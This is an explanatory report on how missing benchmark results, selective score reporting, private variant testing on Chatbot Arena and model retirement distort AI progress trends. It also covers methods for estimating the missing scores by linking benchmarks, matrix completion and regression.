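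slope = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is a model's release date, yᵢ is its score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A score's effect on the slope is proportional to the distance between the model's release date and the average date, so even an unusual score has no effect if the model was released on the average date.

The next table lists five invented models, released a year apart. The trend in their scores has a slope of 4 points a year. The last column gives the slope after removing that row's model.

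| Year | Score | Distance from the line | Slope without this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9 | −2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 20 | +1 | 3.5 |

The middle model is the furthest from the line, but removing it doesn't change the slope. Removing the first or last model changes the slope by 0.5 points a year, an eighth of its value. The models from years 1 and 3 are exactly on the line, but even if one were a point away, removing it would change the slope by only about 0.14.

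The direction of the error depends on whether the missing model scored above or below the trend line and whether it came early or late in the series. Losing an unusually strong early model makes progress look faster, and losing an unusually strong recent one makes it look slower. Retirement and restriction tend to create gaps at the two ends of a series, where a missing result changes the slope most.

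### Selective reporting

Developers choose which scores to publish with a new model. They often drop saturated benchmarks, but they can also leave out tests on which the model did badly.

In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared the public scores of Indian models with those of four leading models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. They found no scores for any of the four on MMLU, the mathematics test MATH-500, or the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, and would rank as the best model on both if only the scores in the survey were counted. But it is far behind on tests where the leading models have published scores, with 78.7% against 94.1% on GPQA Diamond and 11.2% against 64.7% on Humanity's Last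 Exam.

Missing scores caused by saturation do little harm if the evaluator recognizes the cause. Several earlier models scored above 90% on MMLU, so a stronger model's missing score is probably near the top, and the evaluator can end that trend where saturation began. A score withheld because it was unflattering is harder to estimate. Claude Opus 5 had the survey's highest score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, at 79.2%. Anthropic published no score for it on three other programming benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol led all three. Opus 5 may have done worse on those benchmarks, or Anthropic may never have run them.

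Agarwal and Jain use "not reported" for all such gaps because the public record doesn't show why the results are missing. They apply the same caution to the 12 organizations building AI models with support from India's government. Ten of them had no public scores in the fields surveyed, but some may not have finished a model yet.

These choices also affect collections of published scores. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) ranks 288 models using 452 public benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a series of contests between pairs of models that have scores on it. Models without a score are left out, which Hudson considers neither a reward nor a penalty. That is reasonable only if scores are missing for reasons unrelated to the results. If Models A and B are each better on five of ten benchmarks, but B's developer publishes all five wins and only one loss,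 B appears to lead 5 to 1.

Hudson also gives each benchmark a weight:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the top ten recent scores are, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency measures how new those models are. Hudson scales each factor from 0 to 1. The formula automatically gives a low weight to saturated benchmarks, but also to informative benchmarks that developers avoid. In Hudson's example, a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.9, a coverage of 0.2 and a recency of 0.3 has a weight of only 0.054. If developers had stopped reporting that benchmark because their models did badly on it, it would barely affect the ranking even though it separates the models well.

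Hudson says one limitation of the ranking is that its missing results are not random. Leading proprietary models have the most scores, while smaller open-weight models and models for languages other than English have fewer. These gaps are a particular problem for lag and price trends.

Evaluators can avoid selective reporting by running the models themselves. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), tested 30 models under the same conditions. Before that, the average model had results on fewer than three of HELM's 16 core scenarios (17.9%), and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised coverage to 96.0%. This was possible because the team had access to all 30 models, including some that were closed to the public. Outsiders can no longer run one of them, the original GPT-3, on a new benchmark.

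### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Results can still be missing not at random when one organization runs every test, if developers see their scores before deciding which model to release. This is the central complaint of Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, about Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then estimates ratings so that

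probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the models' ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, not counting ties.

Several developers tested unreleased variants on LMArena under code names. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 pairs of answers between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's ranking for models that read images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origin. LMArena published ratings only for models that their developers released, so the public never saw how the other variants had done.

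#### How much choosing the best variant helps

Choosing the highest of several uncertain ratings produces an upward bias, even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner has probably also been lucky. If the variants' ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

expected gain from choosing the best of N = s · c(N)

where c(N) is about 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on s, and the two sides disagree about it.

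Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but also one of about 50 points from testing 20. These can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants should increase the gain. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the variants' ratings arbitrarily, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The next table applies the formula to each claim.

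| Claim | Implied s | Gain from 2 variants | From 10 | From 20 | From 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena: 11 points from 50 variants | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Singh and colleagues: 50 points from 20 | 27 | 15 | 41 | 50 | 60 |
| Singh and colleagues: 100 points from 10 | 65 | 37 | 100 | 121 | 146 |

Random variation in 3,000 votes would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. LMArena's figure therefore seems to apply to equally good variants, while the larger figures apply only if voters actually like some variants more than others.

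Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings still gains. The intervals for the two different versions also overlap, so the 38-point gap doesn't show how much better one of them was.

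LMArena's stronger argument is that votes continue after release. These new votes don't have the same bias, so the part of the gain that comes from luck shrinks. If a rating starts 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 27,000 votes should reduce the error to about 1 point. The real differences between variants remain, and LMArena thinks it is good for developers to find and release the variant that voters prefer. Part of the upward trend in ratings may therefore come from developers selecting for the preferences of the site's voters.

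Access to the site's data could have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, compared with 23.5% for the version trained on none. Its MMLU score did not improve. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how human voters would have rated the models.

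LMArena first responded by stressing that it publishes only the released model's score. Willison was disappointed because he thought LMArena had ignored the main problem, that developers could test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. He also argued that the missing scores would help people judge how well a company builds models.

#### Models that quietly stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as deprecated. The site had dropped 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The imbalance is fairly small. Some removals were unavoidable because developers had stopped offering the models.

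A dropped model keeps a rating based on old votes, while the prompts continue to change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Comparing an old model's rating with a new one's is therefore a form of splicing, like keeping GPT-4's old time horizon in METR's revised series.

Two simulations show that removing models can distort a ranking. In the first, four models competed on a mixture of two kinds of task, which shifted from mostly one kind to mostly the other. Dropping one model halfway changed the order of all four. The second simulation had seven models with known strengths. The ratings put them in the right order when every model could meet every other, but misplaced four of the seven when the comparisons split into separate groups. The votes could still be used to rank models within each group, but no votes compared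 models in different groups. Both simulations were designed to make the rating method fail, so they don't show how much removals distorted the real ranking.

#### The reply and the promised changes

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and LMArena is defending its own ranking. LMArena denies favoring large companies and notes that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying it tries to meet all testing requests within its capacity.

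LMArena also rejects a claim that open models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and puts their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (about 8.9% of the data) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%). Together these come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

In its reply, LMArena announced three changes. It would state explicitly that any developer may test several variants before release, and it would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena would also label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. By Singh and colleagues' counts, Meta tested 27 variants and Google tested 10, so this rule would have applied to Meta but not to Google.

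The paper had recommended that LMArena permanently publish every variant's score and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, for example three. The announced changes included neither. Waiting for new votes reduces the effect of luck, but without the missing scores outsiders still can't tell how many attempts a developer needed to produce its best model.

### Checks that a study can run

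The simplest check is to leave out one model at a time and refit the trend. The next table shows the results for the seven models with both old and new values in METR's January 2026 comparison, using the new time horizons.

| Model left out | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 138 days |
| GPT-4-0314 | 113 days |
| GPT-4-1106 | 153 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 137 days |
| o3 | 139 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 137 days |
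| GPT-5 | 141 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 139 days |

Leaving out either version of GPT-4 changes the result by 15 to 25 days, because they are the only two models from 2023. Both are retired, so a new test could not include them. The result changes by at most 3 days if any one of the 2025 models is left out, even the most recent, Claude Opus 4.5, because there are five models from that year.

This check covers only models that have results, and varying the method has the same limitation. Hudson compared four ways of weighting the benchmarks and found correlations above 0.90 between the resulting rankings. But all four used the same published scores, so the agreement doesn't show whether missing scores would have changed the order.

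When a model has no result, an evaluator can calculate the trend twice, once with the lowest plausible score and once with the highest. Suppose the last score in the invented five-model example is missing. The developer claims that the model is at least as good as its predecessor, which scored 15, and the evaluator considers anything above 25 implausible. The slope is then between 3 and 5 points a year. If the study's conclusion holds even at the lower slope, the missing score doesn't affect it. If the range is too wide to be useful, the evaluator should report that instead of choosing a convenient value in the middle.

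The same method gives a range of dates for a jump. If o1-preview and o1-mini had no scores, an evaluator could assume they were no better than o1. The frontier could then have reached o1's level as early as September 12 or as late as December 17, 2024.

A study should publish the names and release dates of the models it left out and explain why each was left out. These explanations help readers judge which class of missing data applies and what they can do about it.

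| Reason for the gap | Likely class | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator chose models by lot to save money | Completely at random | Fit a line as usual, but treat the frontier as a lower limit |
| The developer retired the model before the test existed | At random, if release date and earlier scores explain the gap | Estimate the result from earlier benchmarks |
| The developer published no score, for unknown reasons | Possibly not at random | Run the model, or calculate the trend with low and high values |
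| The developer saw the score and withheld it | Not at random | Ask for the score, or calculate the trend with low and high values |

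## Estimating missing results by linking benchmarks

When nobody can run a retired model on a new test, an evaluator may still be able to estimate its score from its results on earlier tests. The estimate relies on bridging models, which have results on both the new test and one of those earlier tests. Their scores show how much harder the new test is, so the evaluator can work out how the retired model would probably have scored.

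### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues describe each model by one number, its capability C, and each benchmark by two, its difficulty D and its slope a. The expected score is

expected score = σ(a · (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that METR also uses for its time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty on its Capabilities Index but different slopes, WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21). To go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

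The method resembles item response theory, which testing organizations use to compare students who took different exams. That theory normally uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score because individual answers are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the result.

Ho and colleagues' table of scores is only about 19% full. The fitting program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. It doesn't use release dates or training costs, so the fit doesn't depend on assuming that newer models are better.

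The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation but fits it with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit equals roughly 24 index points. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores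 near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability.

The main trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 index points a year. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some of the benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. Adding about 100 scores for models from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42. The period covered therefore affected the trend more than randomly dropping benchmarks usually did.

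Ho and colleagues also tested the method with 10-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the scores and predicting the remaining tenth. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% gave almost the same accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose that Tests A and B both have a slope of 1 and that Test A has a difficulty of 0. Model X scored 73% on Test A before its developer retired the model. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, X has a capability of 1.

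Model Y has taken both tests, so it can serve as a bridging model. It scored 88% on Test A, which gives it a capability of 2. It scored 27% on Test B, and σ(−1) is about 0.27, so Test B's difficulty is one unit above Y's capability, or 3. X's capability is two units below that difficulty, and σ(−2) is about 0.12, so X's expected score on Test B is about 12%.

| Model | Capability | Test A (difficulty 0) | Test B (difficulty 3) |
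|---|---|---|---|
| X (retired) | 1 | 73% | *12%, estimated* |
| Y (bridging) | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Z (new) | 3 | *95%, estimated* | 50% |

The same link lets the evaluator compare X with Model Z, which has taken only Test B. Z is two units more capable than X, although they have no test in common.

The weak point is Y's score on Test A. Suppose it had been 97%, give or take 1.5 points. A score of 95.5% implies a capability of 3.06 and a score of 98.5% implies 4.18, so Y's capability is uncertain by about 1.1 units. The estimate of Test B's difficulty depends on Y's capability, so it is uncertain by the same amount. Test A has WinoGrande's difficulty and slope, so these units match those of Ho and colleagues, and 1.1 units is about two years of frontier progress.

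For small errors, the effect is approximately

error in capability ≈ error in score / (a · p · (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. An error of 1.5 points changes the capability estimate by about 0.14 units at 88%, but by about 0.5 units at 97%. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the general trade-off. A test whose questions are all about equally hard measures precisely, but only in a narrow range. One with more varied questions covers a wider range less precisely unless it has more of them.

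A good bridging model therefore scores well away from 0% and 100% on both tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. Both scores are useful evidence of its capability, so the model helps link the two tests.

If two tests are too far apart in difficulty, no model can link them well. With slopes of 1 and a gap of six units, even a model halfway between them would score about 95% on the easier test and 5% on the harder one. The evaluator would need another benchmark of intermediate difficulty. Links can form a chain, but their errors accumulate. Three links with independent standard errors of 0.2 units have a combined standard error of about 0.35.

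### What happens without bridging models

Suppose that X took only Test A and Z took only Test B, that nobody took both, and that each model scored 73%. All of the following solutions fit these scores perfectly:

| Solution | Difficulty of A | Capability of X | Difficulty of B | Capability of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is harder | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The tests are equally hard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B is easier | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

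We can tell from the scores that each model is one unit above the test it took, but not how far apart the tests are. Testing a hundred more models on A and another hundred on B wouldn't help if no model took both.

A fitting program may still produce an answer. If it penalizes extreme values, it will choose one of these solutions because of the penalty, not the evidence. An evaluator should therefore count the bridging models and check how informative their scores are before relying on the result.

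According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic maintains an internal version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect these to the public benchmarks, so the internal values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Retirement makes such gaps more likely. Most of the hosted models of 2023 and 2024 can no longer be run, so they can't link a test written in 2026 to older tests, and the strongest models still running may score close to 100% on the tests those older models took. For example, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reports that nobody had run eight old question-answering benchmarks on any model released after mid-2024, and recommends running current models on them.

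The bridging model only needs to be moderately good at both tests, so a small new model or an open-weight one that is still available may work well. However, a small model may have learned the old test's questions during training. Its score on that test would then be too high, which would make the new test look harder than it is and progress between the two tests look faster than it was.

METR's time horizons put all tasks on one scale, human working time, so they need no bridging models. But they depend on tasks of the same length in both suites being about equally hard for models. GPT-4's values changed after METR revised its suite, which shows that this assumption is not always safe.

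### Lessons from educational testing

Schools have long needed to compare students who took different exams. Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, developed ways to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* presents this work as a model for AI evaluation. Test equating means adjusting scores so that results from different versions of a test are comparable.

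In a common-person design, the same people take both exams. A bridging model fills the same role by taking both benchmarks. The design suits models better than students in one respect, because a fixed model version doesn't learn or get tired between tests. The evaluator still has to use comparable harnesses and make sure the provider hasn't started serving a different model under the same name.

In a common-item design, different groups take different exams that share some questions. Suppose last year's class averaged 65% on its exam and this year's class averages 50%, but both classes got 60% of the shared questions right. The two classes are probably about equally able, and the new exam is probably harder.

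A common-item link can work even when no bridging model is still available. It requires the retired model's results on individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish. METR's January 2026 revision left at least 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged, so an evaluator with the saved runs could use those tasks to link an old model's results to the new suite. The change of harness would still complicate the comparison.

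The shared questions must also remain equally hard. If they have leaked into the training data of newer models, those models will do unusually well on them, and progress will look faster than it was.

### Other ways to fill the table

#### Matrix completion

Matrix completion estimates the empty cells of a table from a few factors that explain most of the filled ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used it on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that was 23.3% full. Their original table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks but was only 7.6% full, so they merged near-duplicates and dropped rows and columns with few results.

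Their method, BenchPress, first stretches percentage scores near 0% and 100% in the same way as Gundlach and colleagues, then predicts

stretched score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets describe how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model's profile, and v₁ and v₂ describe how much the benchmark depends on each part of it. For example, suppose the overall level is 0, the model offset is 1 and the benchmark offset is −0.5. Without the last two terms, the prediction would be σ(0.5), or 62%. If those terms add up to −0.5 because the model is weak at this kind of task, the prediction falls to σ(0), or 50%.

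Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors predicted hidden scores better than one, or than three or more. One factor mostly tracks general capability, and the other separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web-search tests. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. This is weak evidence because those parts are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six models.

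#### Regression on related benchmarks

Regression predicts a score on one benchmark from scores on others that tend to rise and fall with it. The evaluator fits a line to the models tested on two benchmarks, then uses it to estimate the missing score of a model tested on only one of them. This method also needs bridging models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least five shared results for each pair of benchmarks. Their best regressions were about as accurate as BenchPress but could fill only about 84% of the hidden cells.

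Ho and colleagues used regression to convert their capability scale into METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

They fitted the line to about 60% of the models with time horizons and used the rest for validation. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for a similar line based only on GPQA Diamond. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the formula gives 3.8 minutes, compared with METR's values of 5.4 minutes on its old suite and 3.5 on the new one. For GPT-5, it gives 181 minutes, compared with METR's 138 and 214. The GPT-5 example shows that the estimate can be off by tens of minutes for a strong model. Neither example tests the formula independently, since the models may have been among those used to fit it.

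#### Pairwise ratings

Pairwise ratings such as Hudson's use only wins and losses on shared benchmarks. They therefore avoid comparing percentages on tests with different scales.

Pairwise ratings count a win by one point as much as a win by 40. This matters little for choosing between two models but makes the ratings less suitable for measuring how fast models improve. If a new model beats an old one on all ten shared benchmarks, the ten wins show which is better but not by how much. Singh and colleagues' simulations showed that pairwise ratings also need comparisons that connect all the models.

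### How accurate the predictions are

Researchers usually test these methods by hiding known scores, predicting them and checking the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and the results of all the other models. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

Scores hidden at random from a results table are fairly easy to predict, because a model missing a score on one mathematics test may still have one on a similar test. Retirement and restriction instead leave whole blocks of the table empty.

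In a more realistic test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 new models, using only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores. The median error was only slightly higher, at 4.83 points. Another measure of accuracy is whether the completed table puts models in the right order. BenchPress preserved 92.1% of pairwise rankings on the same benchmark, with an allowance of five points in the true scores.

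A median can hide large errors, since half of the errors exceed it. A few of these would matter a great deal if they involved the first or last model in a trend.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, got less encouraging results on a related problem, predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small part of it. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods worked best for models similar to those already in the data. When a new model was more accurate than all the earlier ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat simply averaging its scores on a random sample of questions. The researchers' own method did, but only modestly.

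These results are compatible. A newly released model isn't necessarily stronger than every earlier one, so predicting its results may not require extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods with a random sample, which is a strong alternative because it contains the new model's real answers. An evaluator who can run even a few questions on a restricted model should probably do so rather than rely entirely on other models' results.

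*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) also holds out whole models, about a tenth of them at a time. It reveals their available scores on one to 15 selected benchmarks and predicts the rest. This tests whether relationships learned from some models apply to others. But a retired model has scores only on the benchmarks that somebody happened to run, which may be less informative than a selected set.

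Predicting new models' scores from old ones also doesn't show how well a method predicts old models' scores from new ones, which is what estimating a retired model's missing results requires. To check that, an evaluator could take a benchmark with scores for both old and new models, hide the scores of all models released before a certain date, and predict them from the newer models' scores. The errors would be a better guide to the uncertainty of a retired model's estimated score than errors from predicting randomly hidden scores.

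The evaluator should measure these errors on the capability scale as well as in percentage points. If the prediction for an old model is 2% and its true score is 0.5%, the error is only 1.5 points, but with a slope of 1 it corresponds to 1.4 units of capability, or about two and a half years of frontier progress.

None of these tests can show whether a method overestimates the scores that developers withheld.

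### Objections and replies

#### Uneven abilities

A single number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that their method predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low index value even if it is very capable in its field.

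The single number is still useful, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a field to be included in that field's index, and some old models may not have them.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, which predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of its table of scores was filled in, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. To get a stable result, the paper assumed, among other things, that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before, with a larger expected gain after a longer gap. The data can override this assumption, but when a model has few scores, the assumption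 partly determines its estimated abilities, which is a problem when using them to measure how fast models improve.

*Certifiable Evaluation* shows mathematically that a benchmark can't provide a useful guarantee about performance on unseen tasks if it has fewer tasks than there are capabilities underlying performance. More detailed statistical models of ability therefore work best for well-tested AI models, and many retired models have too few scores to support them.

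#### Different harnesses and self-reported scores

Many scores in these tables come from developers, who use different harnesses and may publish only their best results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a different harness can change a score by more than 5 points, and that repeated runs with the same prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points. Their method therefore predicts the score that would probably appear in the public record, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

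Epoch AI replies that it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. To look for signs that developers had inflated their results, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major developers had reported with benchmarks they had not. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

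This reply works less well for retired models, because an evaluator can rerun a test to check a current model's self-reported score but can only accept or discard a retired model's score. If old scores come mostly from developers and new ones mostly from independent tests, the old scores may be too high in comparison, which would make progress look slower than it was.

#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Ho and colleagues show that a forecast made at the start of that month would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Epoch AI now estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that METR's series accelerated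 by 40% in October 2024.

The linking method assumes nothing about the speed of progress, so a change in speed doesn't by itself make it unreliable. The more serious problem is that reasoning may help much more on some tests than on others. In the worked example, suppose Test A measures knowledge, Test B measures mathematics, and Y is a reasoning model that scores 50% on B instead of 27%. The evaluator would then estimate B's difficulty as 2 instead of 3 and predict that X would score 27% on it instead of 12%. If X can't reason in this way, the 27% prediction is probably much too high.

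The best protection is to use several bridging models of both kinds and estimate the new test's difficulty separately for each kind. If the two estimates differ a lot, the evaluator should use the models most similar to the retired one. There is some evidence that the general approach still works despite such changes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors still gave the best predictions when they learned the pattern from older models and applied it to newer ones.

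#### Changes to past values

Every new result can change the estimates for all models, including those retired long ago. Epoch AI says values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. In Ho and colleagues' analysis, adding the scores from before 2023 lowered GPT-5's estimated capability from 2.65 to 2.61 and raised the original GPT-4's from 1.60 to 1.62, narrowing the gap between them by about 6%.

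The anchors can cause further changes. Epoch AI fixes the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. If new data showed that the real difference between them was 5% smaller than estimated, all other distances on the published scale would grow by about 5%. A model 10 points above GPT-5 would move to 10.5 points above it, even though nobody had tested it again.

New bridging results can make old estimates more accurate, so revising them isn't a fault in itself. But an evaluator should take all the values in a trend from the same edition of the index and record its date, because combining a value published last year with one published today would be another form of splicing.

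### Using estimated scores in a trend

An estimated score adds no new observation. Suppose an evaluator enters the predicted 12% in X's empty cell and runs the fit again. The estimate of X's capability stays at 1, because the 12% was calculated from that estimate. But the program now has two scores for X instead of one, and if it treats them as equally precise and independent, X's standard error falls by almost 30%. The method also appears to fit the data better, because the added score matches its prediction exactly.

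The evaluator should therefore estimate capabilities only from measured scores and carry the uncertainty in those estimates into the trend. A Bayesian fit makes this fairly simple because it produces thousands of complete sets of plausible capabilities, difficulties and slopes. The evaluator calculates the trend for each set, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the trend is. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this for its frontier and identifies the record-setting models again in each set, because the order of closely matched models can change from set to set.

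Using whole sets matters because many errors are shared across estimates. Suppose an evaluator knows that X's capability is 1 and that new models released three years later average one unit above Test B's difficulty. If that difficulty is 3, progress was 3 units, or 1 unit a year. If the difficulty could be anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5, progress was between 0.83 and 1.17 units a year. Narrowing this range would require better links between the tests. Testing a hundred more new models on B would not help, because an error in B's difficulty shifts all their estimated capabilities by the same amount.

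Uncertainty also affects claims about which model holds the record. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch AI's index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's published 90% intervals for earlier record-setters such as o1, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro are about three to seven points wide. Some of that error may be common to both models and cancel out when we compare them, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that Fable 5 was more capable.

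## Keeping old models and their results usable

Estimates can fill some gaps, but a real result from the old model is better. Developers can make later tests possible by keeping old models and letting people run them. Evaluators can collect more results from each model while it is still available and save them in a form others can use.

### What a rerun requires

Repeating an old test takes more than the model's weights. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* notes that even with an open-weight model, an exact rerun may also depend on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the configuration, the software that runs the model, the hardware and the sampling settings. A hosted model may have other parts that only its developer can supply.

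| Part | Who usually has it | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Nobody can run the model |
| Tokenizer, configuration and serving software | Developer | The weights are unusable or give different answers |
| Built-in tools and hidden instructions | Developer | The model works under different conditions from before |
| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Evaluator, within the developer's limits | Old and new scores may not be comparable |
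| Tasks, prompts and harness | Evaluator | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Judge model, if an AI scores the answers | The judge's developer | Nobody can score new answers in the same way |

Some of these parts disappear with the model. When OpenAI withdrew the coding model codex-mini-latest in February 2026, it also stopped supporting the shell tool that the model used to run commands on a user's computer. No other model could use that version of the tool. To repeat an old coding test, an evaluator would need both the model's weights and a working copy of the tool.

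Evaluators can also lose their own test materials if they keep them on a developer's platform. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts feature, which let customers write a prompt once and reuse it by name, to shut down on November 30, 2026, the same day as its Evals platform. It advised customers to move the prompt text into their own code. Anyone who had saved only a prompt's name would have no record of what they had asked the model.

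*ROSE* (2026), a method for scoring database queries written by AI models, labels every score with the name and release month of the model that judged it. A score from the April 2025 version of o3 is labeled "o3-2504." A new judge can replace the current one only if it agrees better with human experts on all four of the method's measures, and earlier scores stay on record under their old label. OpenAI scheduled o3 to shut down on December 11, 2026. After that, outsiders can't add new models to the o3-2504 scores, but they can have a new judge score all the saved answers.

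### Preserving weights and giving access

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. From that date, the promise also covers models used heavily within Anthropic. That should include a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview if Anthropic's staff used it enough, but it might not include a model that Anthropic trained, tested and shelved.

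This commitment means Anthropic could bring back an old model, but it doesn't give anyone the right to use one. Anthropic says only that it is exploring whether to keep some models available after retirement. It doesn't mention preserving the serving software or the tools around each model. Anthropic also promises to interview each model before retirement and to keep the interview with Anthropic's analysis of how people used the model. Its description of this process doesn't include new benchmark runs, though that would be a convenient time to do them.

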